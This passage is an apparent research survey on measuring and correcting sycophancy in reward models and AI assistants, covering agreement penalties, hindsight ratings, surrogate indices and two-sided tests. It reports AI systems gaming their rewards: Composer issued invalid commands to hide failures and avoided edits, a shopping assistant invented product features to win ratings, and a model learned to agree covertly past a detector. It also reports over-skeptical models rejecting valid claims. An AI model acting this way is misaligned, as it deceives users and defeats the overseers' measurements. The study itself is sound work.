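The result for flattery may not have been a failure, however. The measure compares reward models with people's preferences, which reflect approval. If people choose the flattering answer half the time and flattery contributes nothing to task success, a company that wants task success has no reason to match their choices. The change was also small, about four pairs in 100.

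Like experiments that vary an answer's wording, rewriting can isolate praise but not agreement with a false belief.

### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

The penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose applies only to answers that endorse a false belief, so it doesn't make the reward ignore agreement. They choose its size, λ, so that the model agrees as often after training as it did before.

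For a single prompt with a false belief, let p be the base model's probability of agreeing and β the strength of training. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the base model's agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over its correcting answers. Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies its weight in training by e^(−βλ), so after training

P(agree) = p · e^(−βλ) · m₁ / [ p · e^(−βλ) · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀ ]

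This equals p when e^(−βλ) · m₁ = m₀. Taking logarithms gives

λ = (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training wouldn't increase agreement anyway, and λ is zero.

The penalty needed depends on the strength of training. In the earlier example, where nine in ten agreeing answers are mild and the tenth is reckless, very weak training needs no penalty. At strength 1, m₁ is 1.35 and m₀ is 1, so the penalty λ is 0.30, which brings agreement back from 37 percent to the original 30. At strength 5, λ is 0.38.

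Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest correction that works. They measure the difference between two models by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, which is zero only if both give every answer the same probability. Let π* be the model that ordinary training would produce, π_λ the model trained with the penalty, and π any other model that agrees no more often than the base model. When the penalty is needed,

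KL(π, π*) = KL(π, π_λ) + KL(π_λ, π*) + βλ · [agreement rate of π_λ − agreement rate of π]

The bracket can't be negative, because π_λ agrees exactly as often as the base model and π agrees no more often than that. The first term on the right is positive unless π and π_λ are the same. Every alternative is therefore further from π* than π_λ is. The penalty shifts probability from agreeing answers to correcting ones but preserves what the model learned in training about which answers are better within each group.

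Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one penalty for all false beliefs. This version holds average agreement constant, but agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with either penalty, and they describe this part of their work as theoretical. As evidence that the approach can work, they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who used a linear probe (a weighted sum of a network's internal activations) to estimate whether an answer was sycophantic. Subtracting the probe's output from the reward reduced sycophancy when the reward model picked the best of several answers. Shapira and colleagues do not determine how well a minimal penalty would preserve the benefits of preference training compared with cruder ones.

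The penalty also depends on detecting agreement reliably. Shapira and colleagues warn that users and assistants often convey a stance through selective framing, and that training against an imperfect detector may exploit its mistakes. For example, suppose a base model agrees with a false belief half the time, each agreeing answer scores 1 point higher than a correction, and the detector misses 30 percent of agreeing answers. A penalty of 1 cancels that advantage, but only for the answers the detector catches. At an optimization strength of 1, the model ends up agreeing 60 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent without the penalty. At a strength of 5, it agrees 98 percent of the time, almost always in ways the detector misses, so the penalty has mostly taught it to agree less openly.

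### Which agreement should the reward ignore?

When most users are right, agreement with the user is evidence that an answer is correct, and a reward model that ignores all agreement loses that evidence. Penalizing agreement only with false beliefs preserves it, but someone has to know which beliefs are false.

One reply is that a company needs this knowledge only for its training prompts, and that it can be imperfect. In the two-by-two example from the experiments, 900 of 1,000 conversations are with users whose beliefs are true. The assistant starts out giving right answers half the time, and training has strength 1. If a checker misjudges 10 percent of true beliefs and 10 percent of false ones, it correctly flags 90 false beliefs, and the penalty of 0.98 prevents about 20 wrong answers to those users. It also wrongly flags 90 true beliefs, which results in about 9 fewer right answers.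 The penalty is still worthwhile, but if 95 percent of users were right, the gains and losses would nearly cancel.

Another option is to make the reward ignore the user's stated view instead of agreement. A company could require a given answer to get the same score whatever view the user expresses, most simply by deleting that view from the prompt before the reward model scores the answer. A right answer then wouldn't lose points for agreeing with the user, and nobody would have to label beliefs as true or false. The four phrase tests don't cover this approach, since they vary only the wording of the answer.

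The resulting reward is an average over users with different beliefs. With the approval rates from the two-by-two example, if 80 percent of the people who ask a question are right about it, right answers average 84 percent approval and wrong ones 48 percent. The reward then favors the right answer even for users who don't want to hear it, and this holds as long as more than about 29 percent of the people asking are right. Below that, the reward favors the misconception for everyone, including users who know better.

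Deleting the user's view is also hard when the user implies it without stating it. Someone who asks how to space out leftover antibiotics for a cold assumes that antibiotics help with colds, and the question makes no sense without that assumption.

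## Do delayed outcomes reveal whether the answer helped?

Someone who follows wrong instructions for setting up a router may be pleased with them at first and annoyed an hour later. A rating collected then is better evidence of whether the instructions worked. Flattery may also please people at first and disappoint them later, so several groups have tried judging answers by what happens afterwards.

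Some later signals are much closer to task success than others.

| Later signal, closest to success first | What can produce it without success |
|---|---|
| The code passes its tests | Tests that miss the fault |
| The user keeps the code | A fault the user hasn't noticed |
| The user doesn't raise the problem again | Giving up, or asking someone else |
| The user still rates the answer highly a week later | A mistake the user still can't see |
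| The user comes back to the assistant | Habit, trust or a liking for praise |

### Code that stays

Coding tools can use the signals at the top of the table. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on customers' reactions. Cursor collects reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases it in about five hours. In a randomized comparison, this training made Composer's edits stay in customers' code 2.28 percent more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent.

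A kept edit is stronger evidence than a thumbs up, because broken code causes trouble for the person who keeps it. But the training also produced two ways of avoiding bad outcomes without doing better work. One involved commands, which Composer often has to issue, for example to read a file. Cursor at first discarded examples in which a command was invalid, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. If a model fails 30 tasks in 100 and 20 of those failures are discarded this way, its recorded success rate rises from 70 to 88 percent. The outcomes are missing not at random, as on the film site, but here the model controls which ones are missing. Cursor solved the problem by counting invalid commands as failures.

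Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The company noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

### Ratings given in hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that people rate advice by the outcome they expect, and that an assistant can raise their expectations without improving the outcome. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying a television is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. If the chance that it has 8K is 20 percent, the purchase is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. But if the assistant claims that it has 8K, the customer may put the chance at 90 percent and expect a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A rating given at the end of the conversation reflects the value the customer expects, so training on it rewards the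 false claim.

They address this by showing raters the consequences before asking for a rating. Waiting for real consequences takes time and exposes people to harm, so a language model simulates what the user does next and how it turns out.

The test used an artificial shop with three products whose features only the assistant could see. A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and chose which of two assistants had given better service. Training used no human ratings. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product got −1. For a suitable product, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

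A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on immediate ratings reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility fell to −0.71. When the model was trained on hindsight ratings instead, its average rating was lower, at 0.41, but its customers' average utility was higher, at 0.18.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with help from one of two versions of Llama 3 8B. Participants decided whether to buy a product and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

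| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, although one assistant was much worse for its customers. This is strong evidence that later ratings can contain information that immediate ones lack.

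This is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because the assistant's typical fault was inventing product features, which customers found out within minutes. Liang and colleagues ran a separate benchmark that measures how much a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences. Training on hindsight ratings reduced this shift slightly, from a score of 0.685 to 0.667, while training on immediate ratings increased it to 0.700.

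Hindsight also doesn't reveal options the user never heard about. Liang and colleagues report a failure case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained on hindsight ratings said only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so the outcome looked good, even though the customer overpaid by $180.

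### When a model simulates the consequences

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive to deceive. If it predicts the outcome without access to the conversation, its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant said, and the assistant can't gain by making the outcome sound better. To test this, they replaced the large simulator with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model. Utility was 0.12 with the smaller model, compared with 0.18 with the large simulator and −0.71 with immediate ratings.

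This protects against false promises but not against errors in the simulator's predictions. Suppose a simulator wrongly predicts that antibiotics cure colds in two days. Simulated users who follow the assistant's pill schedule recover quickly and rate it highly, while those who were told that antibiotics don't cure colds stay ill for a week. The bad advice is rewarded even if the assistant did nothing to influence the simulator. The shop was an easy case because a list of features settled whether a product was suitable. Medical or personal advice requires a real prediction, and a simulator trained on similar text to the assistant may share its errors.

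Even an accurate simulation could mislead a rater about the cold, because the user would recover with or without the pills. But a simulator, unlike the real world, can run the same week again without the pills and show raters both versions. Liang and colleagues' raters saw only what followed from the customer's choice.

The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially as the simulation gets longer, but it shrinks more slowly when later outcomes count for more. If each week counts 90 percent as much as the one before, 59 percent of the total weight still lies ahead after five weeks, and 0.4 percent after a year.

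### Predicting a late outcome from early signals

A company that prefers real outcomes may have to wait months for them, while its experiments usually last days or weeks. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to predict the late result by combining two sets of data. One is an experiment that records only early signals, called surrogates. The other is a set of older records that contain both the early signals and the late outcome. The older records provide a prediction for each user:

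index(e, x) = average late outcome of past users with early signals e and background x

The estimated effect of a new version is then

average index with the new version − average index with the old version

"The Surrogate Index" applies its method to a job-training program in California, where the long-term outcome was employment over nine years. Data from the first six quarters gave estimates close to the long-term effect, with standard errors 35 percent smaller than those from the full nine years of data. An index built from early outcomes can be more precise than the outcome it predicts because it leaves out later changes unrelated to the program.

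The method requires three conditions. Assignment in the experiment must be random, or as good as random once the analyst accounts for users' backgrounds. The early signals must predict the late outcome in the same way in both datasets. The most demanding condition, surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early signals. Among users with the same background and early signals, knowing which version someone got must therefore not improve the prediction of the late outcome.

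Flattery can easily violate surrogacy. Suppose that in past records, 70 percent of users who returned within a week had solved their problem a month later, compared with 40 percent of those who didn't. A company randomly gives 1,000 users an accurate version of its assistant and another 1,000 a flattering one.

| | Accurate version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Users who return within a week | 500 | 600 |
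| Returning users who solve their problem | 350 | 300 |
| Other users who solve their problem | 200 | 160 |
| Success predicted by the index | 55% | 58% |
| Actual success | 55% | 46% |

The index predicts a 3-point gain in success, but success falls by 9 points. Flattery brings back users whose problem is still unsolved, so only 50 percent of returning users have solved their problem, instead of the usual 70 percent.

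The company couldn't detect this from the data it would have at the time. As Athey and colleagues point out, surrogacy has no testable implications when the experiment lacks the late outcome and the older records lack the treatment. The index still estimates the effect on the early signals, weighted by how well they used to predict the late outcome. In the table, it correctly converts a 10-point rise in return visits into 3 points of predicted success.

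Athey and colleagues discuss a similar failure with clickbait. An index based on clicks may have worked when advertisements were informative and clicks predicted purchases, but it will overrate an advertisement that attracts clicks without creating interest in the product. They recommend adding other signals, such as time spent on the seller's website. A chat company could add whether the user raises the same problem again. This would help if users with unsolved problems usually ask again, but not with users who wrongly think their problem is solved.

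Hidden differences between users cause another bias. People with more free time use a product more both now and later, so past records exaggerate how much extra use now leads to extra use later. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that in this situation a product change can increase short-term engagement while reducing long-term retention. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to some cases with such hidden differences.

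### Do people return to what helps them?

Recommender companies have compared early and late results many times, and the two usually agree. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, examined 200 experiments at Netflix. Conclusions from an index based on 14 days of data matched those from 63 days about 95 percent of the time, although the index missed a fifth to a third of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the later results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that an index could also help a company choose which customers to target. The index's estimates soon matched actual 18-month revenue, while targeting based directly on one to six months of revenue did no detectably better than the company's existing practice.

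*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, who met for a day to compare experience. They agreed that changes that help in the short run rarely hurt in the long run, and vice versa. But they named some exceptions, including changes to the quality of content, which is the case closest to flattery.

In one such experiment, YouTube gave lower scores to videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than the comparison group's. Facebook switched off several quality controls, including one against clickbait, for some users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Bing deliberately showed some users worse results, they searched harder at first,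 then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

These results support the idea that people eventually tire of content that attracts them without satisfying them. But a reader who clicks on a misleading headline sees the disappointing article within seconds, and someone who can't find a web page knows that the search failed. A user with a false belief, by contrast, may never discover that an assistant's answer was wrong. Also, the late outcomes in these studies measure use and revenue, so they can show that a company gained from better content, but not whether its users' problems were solved.

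Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to infer value from the timing of return visits. They assume that content can bring people back in two ways. An impulse, such as the pull of clickbait, fades quickly, while the effect of real value lasts. In their model, the rate of visits at any moment is

base rate + sum over past visits of [ a₁b₁e^(−b₁u) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂u) ]

where u is the time since a past visit. The numbers a₁ and a₂ are the extra visits that it eventually triggers through impulse and value, and b₁ and b₂ are the speeds at which the two effects fade.

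Suppose a visit triggers, on average, a quarter of an extra visit through impulse and another quarter through value, and the impulse effect fades at a rate of 4 per day and the value effect at 1 per day. At first, impulse raises the visit rate by 1 visit a day and value raises it by 0.25. A day later, the impulse effect has fallen to 0.02 and the value effect to 0.09. A visit soon afterwards is therefore more likely to come from impulse, and a visit days later from value. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, both effects can be recovered from the visit times and the content shown, provided they fade at different speeds.

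The only tests of the method used simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. When the two effects faded equally fast, the estimates of what users valued were very poor. The proof also requires that the timing of earlier visits not affect the content of a session. That is doubtful for chat, where a user may return within the hour to ask about an answer that failed.

More fundamentally, the method separates a fast effect from a slow one and assumes that the slow one is value. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep returning to a platform that doesn't serve their long-term goals, and they don't model addiction. If flattery builds lasting trust, the method will count it as value.

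In one of the experiments that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with an assistant over eight turns. The assistant either endorsed their behavior or disapproved of it, by random assignment. Those who received endorsement rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the assistant more, and said they were 13 percent more likely to return to it with similar questions.

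In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a conflict as the person whom online commenters had judged to be in the wrong. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their trust in it, but the reply affected their judgment just as much. In an exploratory analysis of letters participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50 percent after a sycophantic one.

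Cheng and colleagues recorded people's stated intentions to return after a single exchange, but did not observe whether anyone came back. They also had no neutral condition, so some of the difference they found may reflect a dislike of disapproval. Conlon and Schwardmann found weak evidence that extra sycophancy made people less willing to return. None of these studies measured how flattery affects actual visits over months.

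Still, the results undermine the assumption that people return only to what helps them. Retention falls when users notice that an answer failed and blame the assistant. But a person who never apologizes to a friend may lose the friend, blame them, and turn to the assistant for comfort. In that case, the harm increases return visits, and a longer experiment would only make the assistant look better.

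### Outcomes that have not arrived yet

Advertisers have long had to deal with slow outcomes, because a customer may click on an advertisement today and buy the product next week. In a 2014 paper, *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising*, Olivier Chapelle addressed the error of treating every purchase that hasn't happened yet as a failure. His model estimates both the probability p that a purchase will eventually happen and the typical delay. If d is the average delay and delays follow an exponential curve, then

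P(no purchase after time u) = (1 − p) + p · e^(−u/d)

The first term covers customers who will never buy, and the second covers those who will buy later.

The same error can favor agreement in chat. Suppose users ask how to settle quarrels, and agreeing and correcting answers each eventually work 60 percent of the time. Successes take 5 days on average with agreeing answers, which let people do what they had already planned, and 20 days with correcting answers, which involve something harder. After 10 days, the log shows success for 52 percent of agreeing answers and 24 percent of correcting ones. A reward model trained on that log would learn to prefer agreement, even though both kinds of answer work equally often.

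An analyst who knows how long successes take to appear for each type of answer can calculate that 86 percent of the successes from agreeing answers have been recorded, but only 39 percent of those from corrections. Dividing each observed success rate by the matching share gives an eventual success rate of 60 percent for both. Of the corrections that have no recorded success yet, 48 percent will still succeed.

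ImplicitRM uses the same formula for answers that nobody copied, but a company can't tell from the log how many users were disposed to act. With delayed outcomes, the corresponding unknown is the share of successes that have arrived, which the company can learn by waiting. After 100 days, more than 99 percent of the successes from corrections will have arrived. This only works for outcomes that the company will eventually see, and the delays may differ for a new version of the assistant.

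Later work relaxes parts of the model. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) drops the assumption of an exponential curve. In *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020), Yasui and Fujita instead weight the training examples to account for purchases that haven't happened yet. They prove that the method reaches the right answer with enough data, and it outperformed an existing method in live tests.

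Chat and coding tools can make the same mistake on a much shorter timescale. In a code-completion experiment, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* counts a suggestion as accepted if the developer presses Tab within ten seconds and as rejected otherwise. A developer who spends 15 seconds checking a long suggestion before accepting it would count as rejecting it, so the rule favors suggestions that look right at a glance.

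### When only some users report the outcome

Some outcomes never reach the company. But if those that do are real successes and failures, the missing ones create a selection problem that propensity methods can solve.

Suppose an assistant writes code for 500 professionals and 500 hobbyists. Its code works for 60 percent of the professionals, whose tasks are harder, and for 90 percent of the hobbyists. The company sees test results from 80 percent of the professionals and 10 percent of the hobbyists.

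| | Professionals | Hobbyists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Test results received | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Tests passed | 240 | 45 | 285 |
| Passes after weighting | 300 | 450 | 750 |

The recorded success rate is 285 out of 450, or 63 percent. Inverse propensity scoring multiplies each professional's result by 1.25 and each hobbyist's by 10, which recovers the true rate of 75 percent. The calculation is the same as for thumbs ratings, but it now estimates task success instead of approval. A doubly robust estimator would also work.

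The weights are correct only if, within each group, results for working code are as likely to reach the company as results for broken code. That is plausible when software sends every test result automatically, but less so when users have to report what happened, because people whose problem is solved may not bother. In that case, the company could contact a random sample of users and try hard to get an answer from everyone in it.

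### Long conversations and ignored advice

A late outcome usually follows a whole conversation, so it is hard to tell which answer helped. An assistant may endorse a user's wrong diagnosis of a software fault in its second answer and find the real cause in its twentieth. If the code then works, a reward for the whole conversation also reinforces the endorsement. Jackson and colleagues expect late feedback to become more common at Cursor as its models work alone for hours. They think feedback will come less often but be clearer, because users will judge a complete result.

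Randomizing a single answer within the conversation would isolate its effect, but many other things influence the outcome, so a small effect is hard to detect. If the chance of success is around 50%, a company needs about 100 conversations with each version of the answer to reliably detect a change of 20 percentage points, and about 10,000 with each to detect a change of 2 points.

Outcomes also depend on whether people follow the advice. In Liang and colleagues' human study, participants who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so a warning that prevented a bad purchase produced no visible outcome. Good advice also gets little credit when most people ignore it. Suppose a correct answer solves a problem 80 percent of the time if the user follows it, an agreeing answer does so 45 percent of the time, and users who ignore the answer they get solve it 40 percent of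 the time. If 25 percent of the users given the correct answer follow it, and 90 percent of those given the agreeing answer do, the success rates are 50 and 44.5 percent, so the correct answer's 35-point advantage shrinks to 5.5 points. Comparing only the users who followed the advice would restore the larger difference in this example, but the few people who accept a correction may differ from the many who accept agreement.

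For some questions, waiting doesn't produce a usable outcome. Whether two friends make up, for example, depends partly on the other friend, and sometimes they are better off apart. Asking the user months later whether the advice was good may not help either, because Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice changes how people judge the conflict. A user whom the assistant convinced they were right may rate the advice just as highly then.

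The antibiotics question does have an outcome, but recovery is almost the same after either answer. The harm from taking the pills is occasional side effects and a small contribution to antibiotic resistance, which mostly affects other people. Even with a perfect record of every user's recovery, the wrong answer would score almost the same as the right one.

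## How can one tell whether a correction worked?

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out preference data, recorded choices they set aside before training. The model gets a pair of answers right if it gives the higher score to the one people chose. This is a poor test of a correction for sycophancy because the held-out choices have the same bias toward agreement as the training data.

Suppose 80 percent of users hold true beliefs, and raters pick the right answer for them 90 percent of the time. For the other 20 percent, raters pick the answer that agrees with the false belief 60 percent of the time. A reward model that always favors the answer that agrees with the user matches 84 percent of held-out choices. One that always favors the right answer matches only 80 percent, so a perfect correction would lower the model's accuracy on those choices by four points.

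In a dataset where raters picked the agreeing answer for mistaken users only 40 percent of the time, the two figures would be reversed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters' preference for agreement varies between datasets, so a change in held-out accuracy may reflect the dataset more than the correction. Shapira and colleagues similarly distinguish a proof checker that favors agreement, which is faulty, from a reward model that does so, which may be accurately reproducing its raters' choices.

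### Test items assigned at random

Recommender researchers avoid the same difficulty by testing on ratings of randomly assigned items, as Schnabel and colleagues did. Two widely used datasets contain such ratings: Yahoo! R3, which covers LaunchCast songs, and the coat ratings from the mock online store.

| | Yahoo! R3 | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 15,400 | 290 |
| Items | 1,000 | 300 |
| Ratings of items users chose | 311,704 | 6,960 |
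| Ratings of randomly assigned items | 54,000 | 4,640 |

In *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023), Li, Xiao and colleagues used 5 percent of the random ratings to help correct the model, 5 percent to choose its settings, and 90 percent to test it. They measured how often a recommender ranks an item the user liked above one the user didn't. For songs, it did so 72.7 percent of the time without correction, 72.3 percent with IPS and 72.4 percent with the doubly robust estimator, so neither correction helped. For coats, IPS raised the figure from 74.7 to 76.0 percent, and the doubly robust estimator raised it to 76.5. The best version of their own method, which adjusts the weights until the errors on chosen items match those on random items, reached 74.9 percent for songs and 77.2 percent for coats.

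Schnabel and colleagues had found a large improvement from IPS on the same songs, but they measured squared error, which also penalizes predictions that are all too high by the same amount, even though such an error doesn't affect the ranking.

Random assignment keeps listeners' tastes from determining which songs they rate. In chat, ratings of randomly assigned answers would test how well a model predicts approval. Testing for task success requires questions with known answers, where the experimenter chooses the view the user states so that it doesn't depend on which answer is correct. ImplicitRM's simulated feedback included no stated views, and the stock-phrase tests of reward models varied the wording of the answer rather than the user's view.

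*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends using test prompts in which users take opposite positions on questions with known answers, and scoring agreement and correctness separately. A test based only on signs of agreement may count a response as sycophantic when the assistant politely acknowledges a user's view without endorsing it.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

If the user in every test question is wrong, a model that always contradicts the user gets a perfect score. A two-sided test also includes users who are right. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran such a test on five reward models. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B", and measured two rates:

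- The cave rate is how often a model that picked the right option by itself abandons it when the user suggests a wrong one.
- The help rate is how often a model that picked a wrong option by itself switches to the right one when the user suggests it.

The researchers then tried to remove the models' taste for agreement. A reward model converts each text into a long list of numbers, h, before computing a score. They averaged these lists over answers that agreed with the user, subtracted the average for answers that disagreed, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result, p, is the direction in which agreement moves the numbers. They removed it by replacing h with

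h − (p · h) p

where p · h measures how far h extends in that direction.

| | Cave rate, before and after | Help rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B on BigBench (mixed reasoning) | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B on MMLU (academic subjects) | 50.0% → 36.2% | 82.6% → 37.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |

The first two results would have counted as successes under a one-sided test. In the third, the model did worse on both measures. Across five models and four sets of questions, the cave rate fell in 17 of 20 comparisons, but the help rate fell in 18. Fein and colleagues conclude that the direction that encodes agreement also carries useful information.

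Whether removing the direction is worthwhile depends on how often users are right. On some BigBench questions, the user and the Skywork model favor different options and one of them is right. For every 100 of these questions where the user is right, removing the direction loses about 40 right choices. For every 100 where the model is right, it gains about 20. Removal therefore increases the total number of right choices only if the model is right in at least two-thirds of these disagreements.

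Some corrections for length bias have already gone too far. Developers trained several recent reward models not to favor long answers, and some of these models now penalize long answers. AllenAI's model preferred a right answer to a wrong one 81 percent of the time when the right answer was concise, but only 56 percent of the time when it was padded to nearly three times the length.

Assistants can also be too skeptical. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, asked models to judge claims about cause and effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, rejected 96 percent of the invalid claims but also 60 percent of the valid ones. It would have scored almost perfectly on a test with only invalid claims.

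In another experiment, Chang told models to rethink their answers whether or not they were right. If a is the initial accuracy, b the share of right answers a model abandons, and g the share of wrong answers it corrects, then

final accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)g

Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected all of its wrong answers, but its accuracy fell from 96.7 to 27.3 percent because it also abandoned 75.2 percent of its right ones. GPT-3.5 also corrected every error, and its accuracy rose from 61.8 to 87.2 percent even though it abandoned 20.7 percent of its right answers. The same tendency to change answers can therefore help or harm a model, depending on how accurate it was at the start.

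### Pressure and evidence

A user's unsupported suggestion is weak evidence, so it isn't obvious how often a model should follow it. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) separated sycophancy from rational updating more clearly. The user suggested a wrong answer without giving a reason when the model was right, and the model received a reference note supporting the right answer when it was wrong.

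The researchers trained four small models to resist the unsupported suggestions. For three of them, the training reduced yielding on all four sets of questions. But in nine of those 12 cases, the models also became less likely to correct themselves when given the evidence, either as a reference note or as the user's own claim. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B yielded 33 percentage points less often but used the reference notes 54 points less often. But on questions about little-known people and things, the same model yielded 42 points less often and used the notes about 10 points more often.

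In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models suggested answers that contradicted the models' own. Half of the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of them and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 percent. When they came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, the figures were 27 and 98 percent. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also rarely adopted suggestions from trusted sources. Instructions not to be sycophantic made models less likely to adopt either kind of suggestion, even though the instructions mentioned only the user.

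### Changing only the user's stance

Tests with known answers don't cover most personal advice. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, propose a measure that needs no right answer. They ask the same question twice, adding a remark that leans towards one answer the first time and against it the second. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

S = log₁₀ { [P(yes, user leans yes) + τ] / [P(yes, user leans no) + τ] }

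Each P is the share of questions to which the model answers yes under that remark, and τ, set to one millionth, prevents division by zero. If a model answers yes 80 percent of the time when the user leans yes and 40 percent when the user leans no, S is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. A score of zero means the user's stance made no difference overall, and a negative score means the model tended to answer against the user's stance.

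Six models were tested on 500 items from each of three datasets. On Reddit posts asking whether the writer had behaved badly, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. On choices between two written answers, they ranged from 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.35 for Mistral. On debate questions, Gemma 3 scored 0.66 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.06. Scores generally rose as the user sounded more certain.

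The size of the largest scores mostly reflects the choice of τ. Mistral reached 5.97 with one type of remark, which is possible only if it never chose the reference answer when the user leaned the other way. A single such choice in 500 would have capped the score at about 2.7. The score also depends on which answer counts as the reference. In the example above, the model answers no 60 percent of the time when the user leans no and 20 percent when the user leans yes, so counting no as the reference would give 0.48 instead of 0.30.

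Bhalla and Gligorić used the measure to compare two remedies on the debate questions. Telling models not to be sycophantic helped some of them, but it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and Claude Haiku even more prone to contradict users. The other remedy was to show models ten worked examples of considering what they would say if the user had suggested the opposite. This reduced Llama's score from 0.97 to 0.07 with moderately confident users, but Haiku again overcorrected, scoring −0.37 with the most confident users.

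A model that ignored the user or always said yes would also score zero. Bhalla and Gligorić checked that the models still gave a mixture of answers and that Claude Sonnet still responded to explicit evidence. However, they allowed only one-word answers in the main test, and *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that the trade-off between abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones depends on how much a model may write before answering.

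### Testing again after training

A reward model can pass all these tests and still train a bad assistant. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves that no score on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or replaces the old bias with another. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The proof fixes the reward model, the correction and the test set, and changes only the model that training starts from.

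The starting model matters because training amplifies what a model already does. Suppose a corrected reward model no longer favors explicit agreement but still favors answers that accept a user's false framing. Training would have little effect on a model that almost never accepts false framing and a large effect on one that often does, but the reward model's test score would be the same in both cases.

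In one experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 80 to 84 percent, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia fell from 56 to 41 percent. The same training without the penalty didn't raise confidence or lower trivia accuracy.

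Sycophancy did not change significantly in the experiment, but a length penalty could plausibly increase it, because sycophantic answers can be shorter. In 14,375 answers to Reddit users whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out that the correction had replaced one bias with another. They recommend using the corrected reward model to select answers from, or to train, at least two different starting models, then measuring the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers. Even these tests can only rule out a shift to the features they measure.

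### A feature that should have no effect

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect should be zero, so any effect is a sign of bias. Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24, and a reward model scores the bare answers "408" and "418". The correct answer, 408, should lead by the same amount whatever the user believes. If it leads by 3 points when the user gives no view but by only 1.2 when the user suggests 418, the user's suggestion has cut the lead by 1.8 points. A correction that works should bring that reduction close to zero.

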